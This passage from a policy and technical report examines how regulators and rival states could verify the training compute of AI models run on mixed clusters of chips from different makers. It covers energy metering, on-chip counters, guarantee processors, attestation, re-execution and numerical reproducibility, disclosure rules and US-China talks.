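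Testing a sample of chips would supply the missing energy range. The main A100 experiment needed only a few minutes of measured running time, so a laboratory could add the same experiment to the speed tests described earlier. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed to within 2–3%. If other makers' chips are as consistent, a handful of each type would be enough. The verifier would have to treat different versions of a chip, such as those of the 910B, as different types.

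The verifier can also repeat the declared work on a sample chip. The bound of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chip and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. For chips from different makers, the researchers use an illustrative difference of 0.2, which raises the bound to about 0.54. A verifier who owns only Nvidia hardware would therefore learn considerably less about the Huawei part of a cluster, even with a good meter on it.

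### Counters inside the chip

Counting operations on the chip itself would avoid having to estimate them from energy use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter compute, but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and left them accessible through the chip's firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counts.

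A stronger design would build thousands of small security blocks into the chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. If the allowance ran out before an authority renewed it, the block would stop part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. However, the design would require a new chip, and the blocks would be exposed across its whole surface with no protective enclosure.

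Ansari puts on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Mixed clusters would probably take longest, since operators mix chips partly to keep using old ones.

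### Guarantee processors beside the chip

The most detailed proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), puts the counter in a separate device. The approach, called flexHEG, would seal each accelerator, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the accelerators and their external connections, where it could inspect the instructions and data going in and out. It would sign its records with a secret key, and the enclosure would erase the key if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

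To count the operations in a training run, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result that left the enclosure. The receipt would record how many operations had gone into the result so far. The next processor would add its own accelerator's work and issue a new receipt, and this would continue from the model's random starting parameters to the finished model. If three devices contributed 2 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the final receipt could show the total of 10^24, or only that the total was below 10^25. The processors would have to track the source of each contribution to avoid counting it twice.

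This would suit a mixed pipeline well in principle. Each stage already passes its results to the next, so it could pass the receipts along too, and the final total wouldn't have to reveal how fast each chip was or who made it. An operator that wanted to keep its suppliers secret might accept this more readily than an inspection of its servers.

The receipts could also help show that no other training took place. Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which an operator produces receipts for everything its chips did and shows that they add up to the site's full capacity. But training normally uses only part of the chips' peak rate, so the receipts would have to account for waiting time as well as arithmetic. This is harder for a chip whose peak rate is unknown. If the receipts for H2's Chip B, with its peak of 156 to 312 TFLOPS, showed 86 TFLOPS of useful work, between 70 and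 226 TFLOPS would remain unexplained.

Synthetic training data is another unsolved problem, because a receipt that starts when training does would miss the operations used to generate the data. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable.

A guarantee processor would be difficult to build. The designers want it to withstand tampering by governments, with an open-source design and a supply chain that every party to an agreement can check. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari again rates it "requires R&D", and adds that nobody has worked out how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

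The two papers also differ on how secure the enclosure has to be. Ansari would accept one that clearly shows when somebody has opened it, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That seems enough for counting operations, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can reject the count, and the operator has to explain itself. A device meant to block forbidden training runs needs more protection, because the run may be over by the time an inspector sees the broken seal.

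It might be possible to check computation on existing chips without waiting for new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofits, firmware changes and adapting the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The network card suits mixed clusters because servers from different makers can use the same type of card. However, a card that handles only the traffic between servers wouldn't observe most of the arithmetic inside them. It would need operation counts from the accelerators, or a way to check such counts against the traffic.

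### What every maker would have to provide

These devices are easier to introduce when one company makes all the chips. In a mixed cluster, the total is only as reliable as the least reliable count, so every maker would have to provide three things.

One way to check how much computation was run is to use chips with a counter that the operator can't alter. If half the cluster's operations run on chips without such a counter, the verifier can measure half the work precisely but must estimate the rest.

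The makers would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. One counter might record a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as datasheets do, and another as one instruction. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and a counter might or might not include those. A chip that imitates 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit operations would record more operations than one that performs it directly. Adding these counts without converting them could easily make the total wrong by a factor of two. The makers would also have to label repeated work, because the EU's total excludes it.

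Finally, each chip needs a way to prove that a count came from it. It would do this by attestation, which means signing a statement about its identity and software with a key that traces back to its maker. The verifier needs a reason to trust that maker. A Chinese inspector might reasonably doubt a statement that depends entirely on Nvidia's keys, or an American inspector one that depends entirely on Huawei's. Petrie and colleagues recommend open design and shared oversight of production to address this, but these measures would require rival companies and governments to reveal much of their chip production to each other.

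A signature also tends to reveal who made the chip, so the operators of H2 and Ling-Plus would have to disclose the maker at least to the verifier, or to a guarantee processor that checked the signature and passed on only the count.

### Attestation for many chips at once

Companies already sell a form of attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while a machine processes it so that the machine's owner can't read it. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software it loaded at the start. This could prove that a machine was running software that counts operations, though attestation doesn't count them itself.

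Until recently, confidential computing was a poor fit for large training runs. Ansari's April 2026 statement that it still didn't support jobs on several GPUs is out of date, though it was true of some earlier systems. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a test machine that could use it on only one GPU at a time. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 didn't encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so protected data had to take a slower route through the host processor. The alternative was to give one customer the whole connected group of GPUs and treat the links between them as private.

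Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Operators of the B300 can protect groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin system extends this protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and VentureBeat described it as the first rack-scale system to cover the GPUs, the processors and the links between them. Vera Rubin has entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

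A run on 1,024 chips, the size of H2's four-type job, would need fifteen racks, and the verifier would have to confirm that all of them were working on the declared run. Within a B300 server, a customer can check the state of the GPUs but can't yet obtain signed evidence about the software that manages the switches between them or about how those switches direct traffic, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). The study leaves the networks that join separate servers to future work.

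Attestation of a single Blackwell machine already relies on keys from two makers. The verifier checks a statement signed by an Intel processor and another signed by the Nvidia GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. The same principle could apply to a pipeline with Nvidia chips in one stage and AMD or Huawei chips in the next, if each chip had a suitable key and the verifier had a tool to check them all. The studies cited here tested only Nvidia accelerators, so they don't show how well this would work.

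The protection also has limits that matter more to an inspector than to an ordinary customer. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke confidential computing cheaply, and note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its system should withstand. An operator hiding a training run might attack the machines in its own building this way, while a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers.

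### Timing and memory tests

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on any trusted component. In their method, a verifier sends the GPU a problem over the network, then checks both the answer and how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

The tests used four kinds of problem. One was a search for a number that meets a random condition, which keeps many of the chip's cores busy. Two others were a chain of calculations that has to run in order and a set of large matrix multiplications like those in training. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller GPU, the search took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model delayed it more. The matrix test gave a similar result on an H100.

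The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for an answer that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer. Across 550 trials, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model, the data no longer fitted in memory alongside it and the answers slowed down.

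The first three tests run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses little power but occupies most of the chip's memory, which is a serious problem for training on mixed chips, where some types, like several of H2's, may already be short of memory. The memory test seems more useful for chips the operator has declared idle, where it would make it hard to run a large model without the verifier noticing.

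A late answer in these tests shows that something was competing for the chip, but not how many operations it ran or whether the work was training. The researchers set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and didn't measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They describe the tests as indicators, not proof. Kimpson and colleagues make the more basic objection that the tests run on hardware the operator controls.

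Both chips tested were Nvidia's. Every other type of chip in a mixed cluster would need its own baseline of normal response times, measured on a known sample, and some would need a different test. H2's Chips C and D have 32 GB of memory each, so the 60 GB test wouldn't fit on either.

Different GPU models round numbers in slightly different ways, and chips of the same model produce the same small errors. Monfared and colleagues propose using those errors as a fingerprint, so that an operator couldn't pass the work to another type of chip. A verifier with a library of fingerprints might also use them to check whether an unnamed chip matches a known model, though the researchers don't consider the method secure enough to prove a chip's identity.

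## Checking that the declared training is what was run

Meters and counters can put bounds on how much work a cluster did, but they can't show that the work was the declared training run. A verifier can check this by re-execution, which means repeating part of the declared computation and comparing the results. This is fairly straightforward if the verifier has the same chips as the operator. It is harder on a mixed cluster because different chips give slightly different results for the same calculation.

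### How re-execution works

During training, the operator saves the model's state at regular intervals, including the parameters and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. The operator also calculates a hash of each state, a short code that changes if any bit of the state changes, and sends it to the verifier immediately. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but it stops the operator from secretly altering the state later.

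After the run, the verifier randomly picks some segments of the training, each covering the steps between two consecutive hashed states. The operator hands over each segment's starting state, training data, code and random seeds. The verifier repeats the segment and hashes the resulting state. If this hash matches the one the operator recorded for the end of the segment, the declared data and code lead from one state to the next.

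Re-running parts of the declared training can support a declared token count, which isn't recorded in the finished model. If an operator secretly trained on twice the declared number of tokens, the declared steps would not produce the finished model, so at least one segment of the declared training would have to be false.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the chance of catching a false record by random sampling:

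chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the fraction of records that are false and k is the number checked. Applied to training segments, the formula gives these results:

| Share of segments that are false | 50 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so a verifier can save work by asking for shorter segments. Suppose Ant had divided Ling-Plus's training into 100,000 segments of 90 million tokens. Checking 300 segments would take about 4.7 × 10^21 operations, or 0.3% of the run. A hundred chips, each doing 82 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic as H2's Chip A did, would finish in about a week.

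Storage is a bigger problem. If each saved state of Ling-Plus held the parameters and running averages twice their size, all as 32-bit numbers, it would take up about 3.5 terabytes, and 100,000 states would take up about 350 petabytes. The operator could instead keep every hundredth state, store only hashes of the rest, and regenerate a missing state when the verifier asked for it. Regenerating the states for 300 random segments would mean repeating about 15% of the run, and the operator's chips would have to reproduce their earlier results exactly.

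Random checks are unlikely to catch a single large lie. An operator could secretly train a different model and declare one false segment that jumps to it. If the verifier checks 300 of 100,000 segments at random, it has only a 0.3% chance of catching that segment. The verifier should therefore also check the segments in which the parameters changed most. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older method, proof-of-learning, does this. If the operator spread the jump over 1,000 segments to make it less conspicuous, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

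### Why chips disagree

Chips round numbers after most operations, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The order of addition also changes the result in the formats that AI chips use. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the sum to FP16. One order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

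A chip splits a long sum among many arithmetic units and then combines the subtotals, and different chips split it differently. Tang and colleagues note that the makers' operator libraries, which contain ready-made routines for operations such as matrix multiplication, may also arrange the data differently and add it up in different orders.

Chips that perform operations in the same order can still produce different results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes. Some routines calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different makers' random number generators also produce different sequences from the same seed. Software can correct all of these, but it can't change how a chip rounds inside its matrix units. Nvidia's A100, for example, adds eight products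 at a time in 16-bit work and cuts off the lowest bits, as Cankaya describes.

Number formats with fewer bits make results more sensitive to these differences. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split a model across four GPUs instead of two, which changes the order of addition. This changed about 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16, a 16-bit format.

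### An engineer's tolerance and a verifier's

Tang and colleagues measured how closely H2's four types of chip matched an Nvidia A100. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on the same data and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The percentage difference from the A100's loss at each step averaged 0.391% for Chip A, 0.477% for Chip B, 0.584% for Chip C and 1.215% for Chip D. They accepted all four because their limit was 1.5%.

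That is a sensible way to check whether a chip trains a model properly. Tang and colleagues never proposed it as a test of honesty, and it would be a poor one. Suppose the loss should be 2.5, and the operator replaces 3% of the text with undeclared material on which the loss is 3.5. The overall loss rises to 2.53, a difference of 1.2%, which is within the limit. An operator could also falsify three of the 300 steps completely. Even if the loss at those steps were wrong by 100%, Chip A's average error would rise only to about 1.4%.

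A short test is also weak evidence about a long run. Ant's engineers had already checked that the basic operations gave consistent results when Ling-Plus's training progressed differently after a move between platforms. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes the difference to larger parts of the model, including attention and the router, which chooses the parameters to use for each token, and to errors in communication and the backward pass. Discrepancies that looked negligible in tests of single components had added up over many steps.

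Re-execution limits the build-up of numerical differences because the verifier starts each segment from the operator's own saved state. But a dishonest operator could make a small change in every segment, each within the tolerance. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that a cheat can also use any allowance made for honest numerical differences. This is a practical concern, since Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled proof-of-learning, which compares saved states approximately.

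A mixed cluster makes it even harder to choose a tolerance. If the verifier set the tolerance for each type of chip to match its normal error, Chip D's would be about three times Chip A's, and an operator who wanted to hide a departure from the declared training would run it on Chip D.

### Repeating the work on the same type of chip

If the verifier has the same type of chip as the operator, it may not need a tolerance. Cankaya ran language models on A100s from two cloud companies and got bit-for-bit identical results without any special settings. H100s and H200s also matched each other, so a verifier could use one to check the other. A100s and H100s did not match. The verifier also had to use the same software versions, number format, batch size and method of splitting each layer among chips.

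Those tests covered only inference. Training can use routines that add numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish, which varies between runs even on the same chip. Developers can replace these routines, and some already do to make debugging easier. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of only 2% for a deterministic version of Megatron Core, a widely used training framework.

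A verifier can't buy the chips used for H2 or Ling-Plus without knowing what they are. The operator could lend the verifier some, but that would reveal what they are. For Ling-Plus, the verifier would need all five types of chip and Ant's unpublished record of which segments ran on each.

### Making different chips give the same answer

Another approach is to change the training software so that every chip gets the same result. Arun and colleagues built a library called RepOps that fixes the order of operations. In a matrix multiplication, a chip can still calculate many numbers in the result at once, but it must add the terms for each number in a set order, which leaves some of its arithmetic units idle. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU at a time.

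Arun and colleagues also designed Verde, a way to settle disputes when two parties run the same training and get different models. The parties compare hashes to find the first step at which they disagree, then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats just that operation to see who is wrong. In an inspection, this would protect an honest operator from a false accusation, because the verifier would have to identify a specific calculation that anyone with a modest computer could check. Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest.

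Donaghy and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Verde, have since used RepOps to train a complete model with 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster. Anyone can repeat a single step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the published result. To make this possible, they gave up some features that only certain chips have. For example, all the chips treat extremely small numbers as zero because Apple's GPUs do. They also fixed the order of the training data so that it doesn't depend on the number of chips. Rhyner and colleagues report that the method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

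Srivastava and colleagues let the chips add in different orders and correct the differences afterwards. The operator trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences. Occasionally a result lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The operator therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way where necessary. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical models with this method.

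The method is hard to scale up. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, and the log took at least 18 megabytes for a training step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for 9 trillion tokens would exceed 300 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. The method's 64-bit arithmetic would also be very slow on many AI chips, which are built for short number formats. Copying the operator's choices gives the operator a little freedom to pick among slightly different models, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a backdoor of its choosing.

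CertiSum instead avoids most of the rounding. The product of two 4-bit numbers has very few digits, so a 32-bit running total can often hold the exact sum of many products. An exact sum is the same on any chip, whatever order the products are added in. The software checks with little computation whether a result is certain to be exact, and if not, recalculates it by a slower method. Some parts of training, including attention, always use the slower method.

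Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and again on Nvidia's GB200, and the two runs matched bit for bit. This is the most promising result for mixed clusters, because it covers training on current data-centre chips from two makers with moderate overhead. But it works only in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and neither run mixed the two chips. Three of Ant's five devices don't even support FP8, so they are unlikely to support a 4-bit format.

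### Imitating the operator's chip

All the methods in the previous section require the operator to change how it trains, and most slow the entire run so that a verifier can check a small part of it. Cankaya's method requires no change to the operator's software and puts the extra work on the verifier, who uses ordinary processors to imitate every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU.

The imitation includes the order in which the chip's matrix units add numbers, their internal truncation, and the chip's approximate tables for functions such as exponentials. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter language model, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly except in one layer on the H100 with very short texts, where Nvidia's library used a proprietary routine that the imitation didn't cover. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a similar system that reproduces large matrix multiplications from several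 generations of Nvidia GPU, but only if the GPU that did the original work is known.

Imitation is slow, but the verifier has to do it only for the sampled records. Cankaya estimates that checking between 3,200 and 32,000 text sequences a day would take 3 to 275 modern server processors, depending on sequence length. Imitating the additions, which this estimate leaves out, would multiply both processor counts by at least ten. Cankaya's main text gives a range of tens to hundreds of processors, but on these figures the upper estimate should be in the thousands.

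The method covers only inference. It could still help to check reinforcement learning, in which generating attempts may use more compute than training on them. Extending it to training would require imitating the backward pass and the exchanges between chips, and the operator would have to avoid routines whose order varies from run to run. If that worked with the same tenfold overhead, checking the 300 segments of Ling-Plus in the earlier example would take 1,000 server processors about a month.

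Someone would first have to work out how an undisclosed chip rounds. Researchers have done this for Nvidia's matrix units and for two generations of AMD's by feeding them chosen numbers and studying the outputs. A laboratory with a working sample of a Huawei chip could do the same without the maker's help. The laboratory would also need the operator's software, because the matrix units determine only part of the order in which numbers are added.

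### Comparing results statistically

When exact agreement isn't possible, the verifier can measure how much honest results usually differ and look for larger differences. Cankaya tested this by repeating A100 inference on an H100. While the model was processing the incoming request, using a different method of calculating attention changed the results by about ten times the normal difference between the chips, so a verifier would notice it. Changing the number of requests processed together made no detectable difference. An operator could therefore add undeclared requests to a batch, and a verifier using a different type of chip probably wouldn't notice.

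Ge and colleagues partly address the problem of small changes that add up. In their system, a protected processor repeats randomly chosen steps of a GPU's work. It deducts each small discrepancy from a fixed budget and stops the run when the budget is used up. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the processor recalculates the step in 64-bit arithmetic before accepting or rejecting it. They designed the system to check privacy protections during training and tested it on fairly small models.

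Such a system needs a reliable record of the errors the chip makes when no one is cheating. An operator that supplied the only record could exaggerate the errors to give itself more room to cheat. The verifier would have to measure them on a sample it controlled, as with the speed tests described earlier.

The methods differ most in the hardware they have worked on:

| Method | Training or inference | Tested hardware | Cost |
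|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of chip, Cankaya | inference | A100, A40, H100, H200, L40S | no slowdown for the operator |
| Fixed order, Arun and colleagues | both | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | 58% to 374% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Fixed order, Donaghy and colleagues | training | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times BF16 training time |
| Logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | training | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 20% to 40% more time for the operator, 30% to 70% for the verifier, and large logs |
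| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | training | MI350X, GB200 | 12% to 77% more time than ordinary MXFP4 training |
| Imitation, Cankaya | inference | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | no slowdown for the operator, at least ten times the arithmetic for the verifier |
| Budget for discrepancies, Ge and colleagues | training | GPUs checked by a protected processor | 4% to 15% more time on language models |

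None of these studies tested a Huawei chip or any other Chinese accelerator.

### Re-executing a mixed run

A run that moved between types of chip, like Ling-Plus's, is the easier kind to check because each segment ran on only one type. If the operator saved and hashed the model's state at every move, the verifier can check each segment with a method suited to its chip, such as exact re-execution for the Nvidia segments and statistical comparison for the others. It should check more of the segments that it can compare only statistically, since a dishonest operator would prefer to cheat there.

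In a mixed job like H2's, no single type of chip can repeat a whole segment exactly, but a verifier could repeat each pipeline stage separately on the type of chip that ran it. Cankaya got identical results when splitting a model into stages across one, two and four A100s, because the stages only pass data to each other. The operator would also need to have hashed the data passed between stages.

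For H2's 100-billion-parameter model, that data comes to about 33 gigabytes per boundary in each direction for a batch of 2 million tokens. The operator wouldn't have to keep it all if it could regenerate an exact copy when the verifier asked. Nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of check on chips from different makers.

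## Setting disclosure rules and carrying out an inspection

Most of the checks described so far need something that the operator can withhold, such as a sample chip, a log or a saved state of the model. A rule-maker therefore has to decide in advance what operators must hand over, who may see it, and what happens if they refuse.

### Publishing the hardware or telling only the inspector

The most demanding rule would make developers publish the types of chip they trained on, the number of each, the hours and the utilization. The developer would bear nearly all the burden, but the rule would involve little clerical work. Erben and colleagues point out that any major developer already keeps careful accounts of compute because it is so expensive. They cite Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of the documentation a regulator needs, though the paper doesn't fully describe the training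 data. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes, such as the apparent mix-up of two chips in the H2 paper.

One objection is that naming their chips can harm developers. Rivals would learn how a developer gets by with cheaper hardware, and a company that listed Huawei's Ascend chips might face trouble under US export rules. A softer rule could require developers to publish only their total compute. This would keep the chip names private, but outsiders couldn't check the total.

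Confidential disclosure avoids most of this, and EU law already relies on it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file that covers the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and must give relevant information from it to the authorities on request. The provider prepares the file, and the regulator pays for secure storage and for staff who can understand it. For the largest runs, Erben and colleagues propose that providers submit the hardware details shortly before training starts, once they have committed the chips. The utilization and duration would then be forecasts.

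Operators may still worry about leaks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever collects it. If an operator tells a European inspector which chips it uses, that information might also reach American export officials. A law could forbid inspectors to share it, which would be reasonable protection for a company that only wants to keep its trade secrets. It wouldn't satisfy an operator with smuggled chips, and few governments would promise to ignore smuggling. That operator will probably lie or refuse to answer, so the regulator needs some way to check what operators disclose.

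One way to check a developer's disclosure is to compare it with the records of the cloud companies that supplied the chips. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to get other governments' help or enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. Such proof is less convincing when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

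### Testing sealed samples

An inspector who only needs to know a chip's speed doesn't need to know its name. The inspector could pick chips at random from the racks, seal them, and send them to a laboratory that both sides accept. The laboratory would run the speed tests described earlier and report only the peak rate in each number format. If a tenth of the chips were a faster version, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

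The operator loses the use of a few servers for several days, and the inspector pays for the laboratory. Both burdens are small for a cluster of thousands of chips. The United States already requires laboratory tests for H200 shipments to China, although in that case the chip model is known.

Sealing will probably not hide the name from the laboratory's staff, because a chip needs its maker's software to run. A speed test gives only a lower bound on performance, so the laboratory also has to open at least one chip, which destroys it and makes its origin easier to recognise. At most, an operator can expect that only a few people will learn the name and that they will keep it to themselves.

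The host country may also object to chips leaving its territory, and sending them abroad might require an export licence. Testing them on site avoids both problems, but the inspector must be able to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, for analysing evidence from larger sites. A laboratory built the same way could test sample chips.

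### Presuming that an unknown chip is fast

A rule-maker can also assign every undocumented chip a high rating and let the owner prove a lower one. The American presumption about unidentified chips from foundries works this way. The owner, who has the chip and can have it tested, bears the burden of proof, and the regulator can apply the rule without investigating.

The default rating for unidentified chips has to be high enough that owners can't reduce their counted compute by staying silent. Suppose these chips could have any peak rate from 100 to 1,000 TFLOPS, and the law rates them all at 500. Owners of slower chips will disclose their speeds to get a lower rating, while owners of faster ones will say nothing and have their compute undercounted. If the default is 1,000 TFLOPS, nobody gains by hiding a chip's speed, and an owner who still says nothing either has a very fast chip or has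 some other reason for secrecy.

A high default could be unfair to a university or small firm that has second-hand chips without paperwork and may find a laboratory test expensive. Exempting owners with few chips would avoid most of this unfairness. An H100 running at its full 16-bit peak for a year would perform about 3.1 × 10^22 operations. If the default were set at that speed, an owner of 300 unidentified chips couldn't reach the EU's 10^25 threshold within a year, so they wouldn't have to prove anything.

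Default ratings are meant for enforcement and make poor estimates. An analyst who used the same default to count China's compute would credit each Ascend 910B with about three times its actual speed.

### Duties based on size or spending

Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company based on its size or its spending on AI, regardless of how much compute it used for a particular model. The regulator can find revenue and research spending in audited accounts, so it doesn't need information about chips. Small firms are exempt. California's frontier AI law uses both compute and company size. It applies to models above a compute threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

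The main objection is that a company's size is only loosely related to what it trains. A revenue threshold could cover a bank that only uses other companies' models and miss a new, well-funded laboratory with no sales. Spending on AI is a closer measure, but it can also be misleading. By Ant's own estimates, pre-training Ling-Plus cost only 46 to 57 million yuan, so a spending threshold designed for the biggest American developers would cover Ant only if it counted much more than that one model. Mixed clusters make the problem worse because they often contain old chips the owner paid for years ago, or borrowed chips that don't appear in its accounts.

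These triggers seem most useful for deciding which companies must keep detailed records and admit inspectors. Compute can then determine which of their models are subject to extra requirements. A large company couldn't escape the record-keeping by hiding its chips' names, and the regulator would have far fewer clusters to rate.

### Verification between rival states

A domestic regulator can fine a company that withholds information, but a rival state usually cannot, so an international agreement has to settle what each side will show the other. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their paper covers operations that use thousands of chips for several months, and proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. The right-hand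 column of this table applies them to a site with unidentified chips.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Difficulty with unidentified chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | records of what each chip did | every maker has to supply features that the other side trusts |
| Network taps | data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | inspectors have to interpret each maker's traffic |
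| External sensors, with re-execution | power use and repeated calculations | inspectors need a sample of each type |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | little |
| Interviews | answers from staff, compared with one another | little |
| National intelligence | information from spying and intercepted communications | little |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance if fully developed, and that several would reinforce each other. But they expect that operators could get round the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, and they suit undisclosed hardware well. A technician who installed the servers knows which chips they contain, even if no document lists them. Mixed clusters may also leave more potential witnesses, since engineers from several makers often have to help with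 the software. But a small, loyal team could keep the secret, and nobody knows how often whistleblowing or interviews would succeed.

Ansari reviews several treaty proposals, including an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "pause button" that would combine limits on operations with chip registries. All of them rely on technical mechanisms that aren't yet good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, described earlier, depends less on accurate ratings because its threshold is so low.

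Objections about sovereignty are harder to answer than objections about cost. In 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss AI risks, the Chinese delegation dismissed the American concerns as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

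One response is to reveal less, for example, by using the guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose to confirm only that a run stayed below a limit. Another is to offer something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules. China would then get more chips in exchange for admitting inspectors. That offer is probably worth less than when they wrote, because Beijing has since held back imports of H200s that Washington had approved.

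### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in autumn 2026, but public accounts of it up to late November don't mention compute verification. In September they agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

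Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the US-China AI dialogue, described its agenda in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such testing examines how finished models behave, and a government can do it without knowing how much compute went into them. The two sides set their next round for 27 November, as *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, confirmed.

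Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the week before that date. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Inspecting data centres would require far more detailed commitments.

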